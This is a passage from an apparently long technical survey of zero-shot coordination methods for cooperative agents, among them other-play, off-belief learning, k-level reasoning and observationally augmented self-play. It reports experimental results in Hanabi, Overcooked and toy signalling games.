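which means that q must be greater than 1/9.1, or about 11%. If only 5% of partners use other-play, the 0.9 lever earns 0.045 and any other lever earns 0.106. If half of them do, the figures are 0.45 and 0.056.

Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork call for different choices in the lever game. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to choose at random among the nine levers, which earns 0.11. An agent trained only with such partners never earns anything from the 0.9 lever. In zero-shot coordination, the partner's designer is also looking for a good rule, so both agents can choose the 0.9 lever.

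Hammond and colleagues use symmetries to expose an agent to many arbitrary conventions, whereas Hu and colleagues use them to prevent such conventions from forming. In other-play, the partner is a relabelled copy of the policy being trained, so any change to the policy also changes the partner.

### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in two-player Hanabi by adding it to the Simplified Action Decoder, then the best learning method for the game. They trained twelve models with each version of the method, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. In some versions, the network also learned an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The table gives the average scores out of 25.

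| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| With the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points and barely lowered the agents' scores with their own training partners. The auxiliary task alone raised the cross-play score even more, although it contains no relabelling. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Once the agents had the auxiliary task, other-play added another 4.4 points, or 1.4 if the worst model in each group is left out. Much of this further gain therefore came from avoiding the occasional model that could not play with any of the others. However, the auxiliary task was designed for Hanabi,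 while other-play requires only a list of symmetries.

Agents trained without other-play had conventions that were hard to guess. One agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play the second card". The colour hints of the best agent trained with other-play alone were easier to understand. It used them to tell a partner to keep a card, or to narrow down what a later rank hint meant.

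Some private conventions survived training with relabelled partners. One model used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all five colours alike, so rearranging them doesn't change it and the training doesn't discourage it. A partner that takes every colour hint to mean "keep this card" also respects the symmetry, but the two will constantly misunderstand each other. Such differences were more common in larger networks. The models with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly, and cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated.

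Hu and colleagues had first tried several other ways to stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions. In one, each new agent learned to play with all the earlier ones, starting from an agent that moved at random. After five rounds, the agents scored only 7.22 with their training partners and 2.04 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues also trained two populations of four agents each, which scored about 23.5 within each population and about 20 across them. The two populations used colour hints in incompatible ways, but they still scored well together because they seldom gave such hints.

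All the models in these experiments came from a single team's code, although the argument for other-play is about separate designers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters. They wrote 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, varying the network type, learning rate schedule, initial weights and other coding choices. They discarded 11 versions that played badly even with their training partners. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85.

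Differences in code therefore seem to do little harm if both designers produce competent agents. But the evidence comes from one game and one underlying learning algorithm, and one team chose all the variations. Designers who had never seen each other's work might differ in more important ways.

### Building the symmetry into the network

Other-play gives an agent an incentive to treat equivalent situations alike, but the agent still has to learn to do so. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, instead build this property into the policy. A policy is equivariant if relabelling its history relabels its actions in the same way:

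π(g(a) | g(τ)) = π(a | τ)

for every symmetry g in a chosen set G. If an equivariant Hanabi player would hint at red in one position, it would hint at blue in the same position with red and blue swapped.

Any policy can be made equivariant by averaging:

S(π)(a | τ) = (1/|G|) Σ_g π(g(a) | g(τ))

The program shows the network every recoloured version of the game so far, translates each output back to the original colours and averages the action probabilities. Muglich and colleagues prove that the averaged policy is always equivariant, and that averaging doesn't change a policy that is already equivariant. The proof requires G to be a group, so combining any two relabellings in G must give another one in G.

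Running the network on all 120 recolourings of Hanabi takes a lot of computation, so the experiments used two smaller groups. One shifts the five colours around a circle, which gives five recolourings, and the other can also reverse the circle, which gives ten. Ten agents trained with each group, and the averaging was applied after training. The agents scored 15.45 in cross-play with five recolourings and 16.08 with ten, compared with 15.32 for Hu and colleagues' agents, which had trained with all 120. The agents with ten recolourings also lost all three lives in fewer games, 19.7% compared with 30.8%.

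The differences in score are small relative to the standard errors, which are about half a point. The comparison also favours the new agents, because they all used the same simple network design, while Hu and colleagues' agents used four designs and cooperated best with the simplest. A fairer test averages the policies of existing agents without retraining them. The table shows cross-play scores before and after averaging over ten recolourings.

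| Original training method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

The improvement in the other-play agents suggests that their training had not made them fully equivariant. Even after averaging, they scored far below the 23.77 points of agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that limits how much agents infer from each other's actions.

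Averaging can also destroy information. Suppose there are only two colours. After a red hint, an agent plays its newest card 90% of the time and discards its oldest 10% of the time. After a blue hint, the probabilities are reversed. Averaging over the two colours makes the agent play or discard with equal probability after either hint. The new policy is equivariant, but the agent's partner can no longer use colour hints to tell it what to do. This may be why the agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder alone, which had the most specialised conventions, still scored only 3.61.

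### Finding the symmetries

Both methods require the designers to know the symmetries. This is easy in Hanabi, where the colours are clearly interchangeable, but harder in tasks with less obvious structure. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduced new kitchens for the cooking game, including one where only one cook can see the recipe and the other must infer it from that cook's behaviour. Other-play, applied by relabelling the two possible ingredients, scored 47 in cross-play.

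Benintendi and colleagues kept the same relabelling but replaced the agents' view, which had been part of a map of the whole kitchen, with one centred on each agent. Other-play then scored 116.8. With the original map, the agents had developed conventions tied to fixed positions in the kitchen, which relabelling the ingredients couldn't remove. Ordinary self-play scored 104.2 with the new view, within the margin of error of the other-play result, so most of the improvement from 47 came from the change of view.

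A computer could search for the symmetries instead, but an exact search can be infeasible in large tasks. *Expected Return Symmetries* presents a way to learn relabellings that preserve the scores of good policies, a wider class than the exact symmetries of the task. Its Hanabi agents, trained with a standard algorithm, independent PPO, scored 4.02 in cross-play without other-play. Other-play raised this to 8.61 with all 120 colour symmetries, the complete set of exact symmetries, and to 21.64 with eleven learned relabellings.

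In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) use a method that needs no list of the game's symmetries. Many training methods include an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for spreading its probabilities over several actions. Forkel and colleagues prove that, if the bonus is large enough, training leads to the same equivariant policy from any starting point. The proof covers idealised training with a separate set of probabilities for every possible history, but not the neural networks that researchers use in practice.

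The method still worked very well in Hanabi. With a bonus of 0.01, agents trained by independent PPO scored 24.51 with their training partners and 15.45 in cross-play. Raising only the bonus, to 0.05, changed these scores to 24.48 and 24.45. The new cross-play score is well above the 22.07 that Hu and colleagues reached with other-play and the auxiliary task. After training, the agents always took their most probable action, so they didn't keep the randomness that the bonus had encouraged.

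It doesn't work in every task, though. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The team gets 10 points if he is right and −10 if wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, but separately trained agents use opposite codes half the time, so they average 0. She can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, which leaves the team with 7, or end the game for 1 point. Agents with a large entropy bonus learned to show the animal.

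When showing the animal cost 8 points, it would still have earned 2 overall, but the agents learned to settle for 1. The bonus made Bob's guesses too unreliable during training for Alice to make up the 8 points. The other-play objective avoids this problem because showing the animal scores 2 under it and either light code scores 0. In Yokai, cross-play scores caught up with self-play scores only when the bonus was so large that the agents could barely learn the game.

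A low cross-play score may also come from gaps in what the agents saw during training, rather than from symmetry or convention. Gessler and colleagues give the example of a game in which Alice presses any of several buttons and a numbered light bulb comes on. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always work out which animal it is. Self-play agents still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got every answer right.

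In the original Overcooked kitchens, much of the trouble between agents from different training runs came from situations they hadn't met in training. Gessler and colleagues trained agents by self-play from starting positions that had come up when agents from different runs played together. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the cross-play score rose from 96 to 198. In another kitchen, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8. No agent had ever trained with an agent from another run, so the agents improved by learning to handle unfamiliar situations, not by agreeing on conventions.

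### Competence and a common method

Other-play assumes that the partner is competent, because the partner in training is always a relabelled copy of the agent. It does not prepare the agent for a partner whose training went badly, as happened in half of Wolski and colleagues' implementations. Fictitious co-play deliberately includes such partners.

The two agents need the same approach to finding a convention, but they don't need to share one already. Their designers must both avoid arbitrary choices, recognise the same symmetries and arrive at compatible solutions. Even a skilled Hanabi player doesn't meet these requirements if they have always given red and blue hints different meanings.

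## Taking a partner's past actions only for their literal content

Other-play can't prevent a convention in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", because rearranging the colours leaves the convention unchanged. The method introduced in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) can. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy, π₀, had produced them, while expecting the partner to play well from now on. If π₀ acts at random, the agent learns from a red hint only which of its cards are red. The method needs no list of the task's symmetries.

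Suppose a Hanabi player learns that one of their cards is red while the red stack is empty. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so before counting the cards in view, the chance that this one is playable is 30%. A player who trusts that the hint had a purpose plays the card, while a player who takes the hint literally waits for another one giving the rank, which uses a second hint token but doesn't depend on any convention. Researchers call a policy grounded if, like the second player's, it uses only what the rules guarantee about a partner's action.

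### One policy for the past and another for the future

Let τ be the full history of a game, including the hidden cards, and let τᵢ be the part that player i has seen. Many full histories fit the same τᵢ. If everyone has followed π₀ so far, the player should assign them the probabilities

B(τ | τᵢ) = P(τ | τᵢ, π₀)

Now let V^π₁(τ) be the expected return if everyone follows a second policy, π₁, from τ onwards. Hu and colleagues define a counterfactual value, which combines a past under π₀ with a future under π₁:

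V^(π₀→π₁)(τᵢ) = E_(τ∼B)[V^π₁(τ)]

The value of a single action is defined in the same way. The player imagines a full history τ drawn from B, takes action a, receives reward r and reaches a new history τ′:

Q^(π₀→π₁)(a | τᵢ) = E_(τ∼B)[r + V^π₁(τ′)]

The new policy favours actions with higher values:

π₁(a | τᵢ) = exp(Q^(π₀→π₁)(a | τᵢ)/T) / Σ_a′ exp(Q^(π₀→π₁)(a′ | τᵢ)/T)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with a temperature T in place of 1/β. At a low temperature, the agent almost always takes the best action.

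A random π₀ makes the agent grounded through Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each possible history by the probability that π₀ would have taken the partner's actions in it. If π₀ ignores private information, that second factor is the same for every history that fits what the agent has seen, so it cancels and leaves only the observations. Hu and colleagues prove that any such π₀ leads to an optimal grounded policy as T approaches zero.

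A grounded agent still has a reason to communicate. It expects its partner to act well on the facts in a hint, so it spends hint tokens on facts that will help.

### The cat-and-dog game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with the game that Forkel and colleagues later adapted to study entropy bonuses. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but Bob doesn't see it. She can turn a light on or leave it off, neither of which changes the score. She can lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for 0.5 points.

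The best action for Alice depends on what she expects from Bob. The table gives the average score for each of her options.

| Alice's action | Bob shares her light code | Bob takes the light literally | Bob acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the light | 10 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Show the pet | 5 | 5 | −4.83 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained together by self-play agree on a code, such as "on" for a cat and "off" for a dog, and score 10. Agents from separate runs have opposite codes about half the time and score −10 when they do, so they average 0.

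Off-belief learning with a random π₀ leads to the second column. A random Alice turns the light on equally often for cats and dogs, so when Bob sees it on, he still thinks each animal is equally likely. Guessing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so he takes the 0.5 points. If Alice shows him a cat, he knows it is a cat whatever her reasons, and he guesses correctly. Alice expects Bob to act this way, so she shows him the pet, which earns 10 − 5 = 5, whereas the light would earn 0.5 and ending the game would earn 1. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the agents scored 5 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs.

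The third column shows what happens if Alice expects Bob's future moves to be random as well. A random Bob guesses right, guesses wrong or takes the 0.5 points with equal probability, even when he can see the pet. Showing it to him therefore scores (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 − 5 ≈ −4.83 on average, so Alice does best to end the game rather than give up 5 points for information that Bob won't use.

### Why separate runs should agree

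Hu and colleagues prove that, in a turn-based game of limited length, there is exactly one π₁ for any starting policy and any temperature above zero. The proof starts at the last move, where the player's belief depends only on π₀ and the rules, and the reward depends only on the rules. Each action therefore has a single possible value, and the softmax formula turns those values into a single set of probabilities. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier move in turn, back to the first.

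This argument fails for self-play because Bob's best guess depends on how Alice uses the light, and her best use of the light depends on how he will guess. Each code is self-consistent, so the outcome depends on which one training happens to reach first. Off-belief learning removes this circular dependence by fixing Bob's interpretation in advance.

The softmax formula also gives equally good actions equal probability, so the agent doesn't break ties arbitrarily. The agent loses some reward because it sometimes takes inferior actions. Hu and colleagues show that this loss is at most T/e per decision, where e ≈ 2.718. In the cat-and-dog game with T = 1, Alice shows the pet about 97% of the time, and the pair averages 4.85 instead of 5.

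The new policy also scores at least as well as the old one, apart from this softmax loss:

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max T/e

Here t_max is the greatest number of moves in a game. The proof replaces π₀ with π₁ one move at a time, starting with the last. At each stage, all the earlier moves still come from π₀, so the player's belief is correct and acting on it can't lower the score. If designers repeat the procedure, using each new policy as the next π₀, the score can't fall by more than this amount in any repetition. If the policies stop changing, no player can gain more than t_max T/e by deviating alone.

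### Training on imagined hands

Computing every belief exactly is impossible in a game as large as Hanabi. A simple alternative is to play with π₀ up to some point and train π₁ from there, but π₀ plays randomly and loses its lives so quickly that it rarely reaches the situations a good player needs to practise.

Hu and colleagues instead train a separate network, the belief model, on games played by π₀. It learns to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player has seen, one card at a time from oldest to newest. The main agent then plays games with its current policy, and each turn provides a lesson:

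1. The agent chooses an action in the real game.
2. The belief model suggests a hand that the agent might be holding if π₀ had made all the previous moves.
3. The program applies the chosen action to a copy of the game with this imagined hand, and the partner responds there using π₁.
4. The rewards in the imagined game, plus the estimated value of the agent's next position, become the target for training the agent's network.

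The real game then continues with the real cards. Hu and colleagues call the imagined steps fictitious transitions.

Suppose the agent's partner has hinted at a red card because it is a playable red 1. In the real game, playing it would succeed, and an ordinary learner would start to associate red hints with playable cards. In the imagined games, the red card is usually something else, because a random partner would hint at red whatever the card's rank. The play fails about 70% of the time in these games, so the agent learns to wait for a hint about the rank.

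Hu and colleagues point out that giving ordinary self-play agents the grounded probabilities as an extra input wouldn't work, because the agents could still develop conventions and would stop treating the input as a probability.

### Bringing conventions back

A literal interpretation loses information that partners could convey by choosing what to hint. Designers can recover some of it by repeating the procedure. Level 1 is the grounded policy that results from a random π₀, level 2 uses level 1 as its π₀, and so on.

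A level-2 agent interprets a red hint as coming from a level-1 partner, which hints at cards it wants the agent to play. Suppose such a partner would give the hint 60% of the time if the red card were playable and 10% of the time if it weren't. The prior probability of 0.3 becomes

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

The agent may now play the card without waiting to learn its rank. If its partner passes up an apparently good move, the agent can also infer that the partner has seen a reason to avoid it.

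The first conventions come from the order in which level-1 agents give their hints. They name either the colour or the rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card it can safely play. The next level's belief model learns this pattern, so a hint starts to convey more than its literal content. Later levels strengthen the pattern and add to it. Every run should develop the same conventions, because all runs start from the same grounded policy.

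Linguists have a similar account of conversation, the Rational Speech Acts framework. It starts with a listener who takes words literally, adds a speaker who chooses words for that listener, and then adds a listener who reasons about that speaker. This explains why "I ate some of the biscuits" implies that some are left.

The procedure can't create a convention without a pattern to build on. In the cat-and-dog game, the exact level-1 Alice rarely uses the light, and when she does, she uses it equally often for both animals. A level-2 Bob therefore learns nothing from the light, and Alice still gives up reward to show him the pet.

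### Hanabi with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Hu and colleagues trained each level five times for two-player Hanabi, and compared the agents with others trained by other-play on the same network design. They also tested the agents with three kinds of partner not seen in training. Rank Bot came from an other-play run and hints at ranks to show which cards to play. Color Bot uses colour hints in much the same way, because the researchers rewarded it early in training for giving them. Clone Bot is a proxy for human players, trained to imitate the play in 240,954 games from the website Board Game Arena. The table gives the average scores out of 25.

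| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

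The level-1 agents show how well a team can play Hanabi without conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of another 28%, but that was often enough, as when a player holds a 1 before anyone has started a stack. Because they gave so many hints, they often ran short of hint tokens late in the game. They would then risk a spare life by playing a card they knew nothing about, but stopped doing this when they had only one life left.

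Repeating the procedure three times added about three points in both self-play and cross-play. The agents now acted on inferences from their partners' choices, and still played almost as well with agents from other runs as in self-play.

The scores with Clone Bot are the best evidence that this approach helps with partners trained in a completely different way. Even the level-1 agents scored five points more with Clone Bot than the other-play agents did, although they scored three points less when each type of agent played with its own copies. At level 4, the lead with Clone Bot was eight points. Two copies of Clone Bot scored 21.01 together, which was still over four points more than Clone Bot and the level-4 agents scored. The other-play agents' high score with Rank Bot is misleading because Rank Bot was one of those agents.

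Adding levels didn't raise the score with every partner. Between levels 2 and 4, the score rose by three points with Color Bot but fell by one and a half with Rank Bot. This suggests that the conventions of the higher levels are closer to Color Bot's. In three-player Hanabi, level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for other-play. The best score with Clone Bot, however, was 14.09, at level 2.

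### Reasoning about a partner one level below

The hierarchy resembles an older idea from behavioural economics. In k-level reasoning, a level-0 player acts at random, and each higher-level player chooses the best response to the level just below. In a cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the levels below. Both models describe how people behave in many experiments, where participants often think only a few steps ahead.

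Unlike off-belief learning, these models use the lower level both to explain the partner's past moves and to predict its future ones. At level 1, the partner is therefore the random Bob in the third column of the cat-and-dog table, and Hu and colleagues found that their level-1 agents did end the game. An exact level-2 Alice would show the pet, because a level-1 Bob has learned to name an animal he can see. In the experiment, however, agents at higher levels did not adopt this solution and settled on arbitrary light codes.

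The difference is just as large in Hanabi. In k-level reasoning, a level-1 agent has little reason to give hints because its random partner ignores them. Such agents scored about 4 points in cross-play, while level-1 agents trained by off-belief learning scored 20.85.

Early attempts to build on this weak start went badly. Before other-play, Hu and colleagues tried a cognitive hierarchy, but its agents never scored more than 2.48 in cross-play. With k-level reasoning, progress across the ten levels was erratic. The best score was 6.87 at level 9, and the score fell to 2.05 at level 10.

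In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) got much better results by changing the training schedule. They trained five levels at the same time rather than one after another, so each agent learned to play with a partner that was still changing. They also trained a final agent with partners from the whole hierarchy, drawing about three quarters of them from the top two levels.

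| Training schedule | Self-play | Cross-play | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| All levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| All levels together, with a final agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

This seems to happen because an agent learns its partner's quirks when that partner has already finished training. When Cui and colleagues trained one level at a time, level-5 agents scored 22.77 with the level-4 agents they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with the familiar partners and 19.8% with the unfamiliar ones. When all the levels trained together, agents lost all three lives in only 0.6% of games with unfamiliar partners.

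Partners that are still learning act almost randomly at first and become more predictable later. An agent that trains with them throughout sees more varied situations and can infer less from any particular hint. Cui and colleagues tested this by training one network to guess hidden cards in games played by a finished level-1 agent, and another in games played by versions of the agent saved during its training. The prediction loss was 1.58 for the finished agent and 1.70 for the mixture of versions, so the mixture's actions revealed less about the cards. Training all the levels together therefore pushes agents towards the literal content of hints, much as off-belief learning does by design.

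It isn't clear whether off-belief learning or k-level reasoning works better with the human proxy. Cui and colleagues' final agent scores 16.59. They list 16.00 for level 4 of off-belief learning, but the original off-belief learning paper reports 16.76. Off-belief learning has the higher cross-play score but, unlike k-level reasoning, needs a simulator that can be set to an imagined hand.

### Simultaneous moves

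The uniqueness proof doesn't apply when players act at the same time. In a one-step game there are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on any matching pair of actions.

Hu and colleagues suggest ordering the moves and hiding the first one from the second player, who then assumes it came from π₀. This restores uniqueness, but the designers must agree on the order, because a different order can produce a different policy.

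Taking a partner's past actions only for their literal content can produce a poor policy. In one lever game, two players score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each of the nine equal levers is worth 0.1 and the tenth is worth 0.09. At a low temperature, the second player chooses evenly among the nine. The first player expects this and does the same, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11. Running the procedure again doesn't help, because it builds on the previous round's policy, which never pulls the tenth lever. Other-play finds that lever and scores 0.9.

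### Drift between runs

The theory guarantees one policy per level, but neural networks only approximate it, and the errors can build up. In Hu and colleagues' cat-and-dog experiment, separate runs began to diverge at the higher levels. With T = 1, a level-1 Alice turns the light on in about 82 of every 10,000 games. Suppose that, by chance, 44 of those 82 games had a cat and 38 had a dog. A level-2 Bob trained on them would put the probability of a cat at 54% when the light is on. He prefers guessing to taking 0.5 points whenever that probability is above 52.5%, so he would guess "cat". Alice could then score 10 by turning the light on for a cat, and the two would have a convention that arose from sampling error. Another run might develop the opposite convention. Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularization as a remedy.

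*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues) describes a related problem in Hanabi. The belief model for each level is trained on games played by that level, but the next level uses it in its own games, which can be very different. At the start of the hierarchy, the model is trained only on games between random players, who score close to zero, and is then used to predict the hands of players who score about 20.

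The researchers deliberately made this problem worse by giving teams two lives instead of three and no longer rejecting generated hands that contradicted known facts. The belief model then produced a possible hand only about 83% of the time, and level 1 scored 16.71 in cross-play. To fix this, they trained the model partly on positions from the next level's games. For each position, the model generated the hidden cards, the lower-level policy made one more move, and the model learned from the result. This kept the model's interpretation of actions tied to the lower-level policy while covering unfamiliar positions. After this training, the model produced possible hands more than 99.5% of the time, and the cross-play score rose to 21.15.

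The drift was much smaller under the normal rules. The cross-play score of ordinary off-belief learning peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. When Cui and colleagues also trained each policy and belief model on games with neighbouring levels, the score kept rising and reached 24.30.

They used the same idea to prepare agents for a particular partner, Clone Bot, by adding 3,200 of its recorded games to the training. The agents interpreted past actions as before, but practised in positions that Clone Bot tended to create. Their score with it rose only from 16.19 to 16.64, although they made 29% fewer plays that lost the team its last life.

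Forkel and colleagues later trained six levels of off-belief learning and also scored 24.30. Ordinary training with a large entropy bonus scored slightly more, 24.45, and took over 40 hours per run compared with over 240. But in the version of the cat-and-dog game where showing the pet deducts 8 points, the entropy bonus led agents to settle for 1 point. A level-1 Alice at a low temperature would show the pet and score 2, because she expects Bob to name it reliably. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether off-belief learning holds up as well as other-play when different teams write the code.

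### Conventions that form during play

Off-belief learning fixes the interpretation of past actions before the game starts, so the agent doesn't revise it for a particular partner. If a partner in the repeated lever game always pulls lever 7, a level-1 agent treats those pulls as random and learns nothing about the next one, although copying the partner would score 1 every time. In Hanabi, it wouldn't learn that a partner's red hints always point to playable cards, however many such hints it received.

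Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions within a game. Benintendi and colleagues trained agents to attend to the same card as their partner. This is one alternative, since the agents coordinate using a signal that arises during the episode.

### Competent from now on

In off-belief learning, a level-1 agent doesn't assume that its partner has played well so far, which protects it from reading too much into a bad player's hints. But it assumes that the partner will use its information well from now on. If Bob actually acts at random, Alice averages −4.83 by showing him the pet, when she could have ended the game for 1 point.

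Level 1 assumes that both players understand the rules, but not that they share a convention. The higher levels do assume a shared convention, because they interpret a partner's actions as those of the level below. Two designers can arrive at this convention separately if they agree on the starting policy, the temperature and the number of levels. The falling scores with Rank Bot suggest that a partner with a different history may not share it.

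## Learning the convention a partner already follows

An agent that takes every signal literally gives up reward when it joins a group that already has a code. In the cat-and-dog game, a newcomer who learns that the group turns the light on for a cat scores 10, while one who shows the pet scores 5. But the newcomer can't work out the code from the rules, just as a driver can't tell from a road alone which side people drive on. Language is a more extreme case. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that agents inventing their own way to talk would almost certainly not arrive at English.

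On this view, an agent has to learn a group's convention from evidence, but it may not need much. If a group in the ten-lever game always uses the same lever, seeing one recorded pull raises a newcomer's expected score from 0.1 to 1.

### Self-play with a few recorded actions

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, assume that the group has already settled on an equilibrium. The agent can practise in a simulator and has a small set D of situations and the actions that group members took in them. Ideally, it would compare all the equilibria of the game and choose the one that makes the recorded actions most likely:

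maximize Σᵢ Σ_(s,a)∈Dᵢ log πᵢ(a | s), where each πᵢ is a best response to the other policies

Here Dᵢ contains the recorded actions of group member i. This search is impractical in a large game, so observationally augmented self-play (OSP) trains a simulated version of the whole group and adds the recordings to each agent's objective:

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ Σ_(s,a)∈Dᵢ log πᵢ(a | s)

The first term is the agent's expected return when the other agents follow policies π₋ᵢ. Maximising it trains the agent to play well, but it is equally high for driving on the left and driving on the right. The second term, weighted by λ, breaks the tie in favour of the side the group drives on.

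The second term can also create an equilibrium that the real game doesn't have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If the recordings force one agent to choose A, the other four can still settle on B, and none of the four gains by switching alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing λ to zero during training to rule this out, though a constant λ worked in their experiments.

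### When a small sample is enough

They also prove that recordings help in a simpler learning process, where two players take turns switching to their best response. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which this process reaches it. Before learning starts, the recorded actions replace the starting policy's actions in the recorded situations.

The theorem applies if the process always converges and the game has Markov strategic complements, meaning that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response never moves further away from it. Under these conditions, recordings never shrink the basin of the group's convention, and a recording of at least one situation enlarges it.

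Suppose two drivers pass each other at five junctions, and each does best to keep to whichever side the other uses at most of them. If the starting policy picks a side at random for each junction, the drivers end up on the left half the time. One recording of a group member keeping left sets the policy to left at one junction. The drivers then end up on the left if at least two of the other four junctions also start as left, which has a probability of 11/16, or 69%. Two recordings from different junctions raise the probability to 88%, and three make it certain.

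The theorem doesn't give a general number of recordings that an agent needs. In this example, three are enough because the side used at one junction affects the best choice at all the others. If the convention at each junction were independent, the agent would need a recording from every junction.

### Traffic, language and a stag hunt

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested OSP in three games. In the first, ten agents drive around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reach and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Twenty ordinary self-play runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and on the right. The researchers then placed a newly trained agent among nine agents from an earlier run. Twenty recorded actions, two from each member of the original group, were enough for OSP to learn which side to drive on and score almost as well as an agent trained with the group.

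An agent that only imitated the same twenty actions did badly. Imitation, also called behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the recorded action in each situation. An agent can learn which side people use from twenty examples, but that is too few to learn how to find its destination and avoid collisions. OSP learns those skills in the simulator, so it needs the recordings only to choose between conventions.

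The second game separates these two kinds of learning more clearly. A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which has to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Imitation was enough for the speaker, which only has to learn three symbols. With fewer than about a thousand observations, imitation failed badly for the listener, which also has to learn to move. OSP needed relatively few observations.

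The third game is a version of Stag Hunt in which the safe option is to collect plants worth 1 point each, and catching the stag together earns both agents 5. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt the stag, because hunting isn't worthwhile while the partner is still learning. With a moderate number of recordings from agents that hunted, OSP often learned to hunt too. It then scored more than pairs trained together by ordinary self-play, so the recordings led it to a better convention that it would rarely have found without them.

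The partners in all three games were trained agents that had settled on a convention, and the recordings came from those same partners. The experiments therefore satisfied OSP's main assumption by design.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, drop the assumption that the group plays an equilibrium, because people often play suboptimally. They use recordings of human play only to build a model of the partner, then train a best response to that model.

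"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" (Carroll et al., 2019) introduced the Overcooked kitchens that many later researchers used. Carroll et al. recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each of five layouts. They split the recordings in two and used behaviour cloning to train a human model on each half, one for training the agent and one for testing it.

An agent trained only with a competent clone often let the clone do all the work. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play in four of the five kitchens, then gradually replaced the agent's copies with the clone.

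When paired with the test model, self-play agents struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with the clone did much better and came closer to the performance of an agent trained with the test model itself. A planning program was more fragile. It did well with an exact model of its partner but got stuck in loops when it planned for one clone and played with the other.

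Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the clone outscored both self-play and a population of agents that learned together, and in the other two it roughly matched the better of them. Its overall advantage over both was significant (p = 0.01 against self-play, p < 0.01 against the population).

After inspecting the games, the researchers excluded 41 from these figures, mainly because people did nothing or deliberately got in the agent's way. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The clones were also poor in two kitchens, and they couldn't adapt during a game as people do.

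People walked either way round the ring-shaped kitchen, while self-play agents usually kept to one direction and collided with people repeatedly until the people gave way. The agent trained with the clone could lead or follow.

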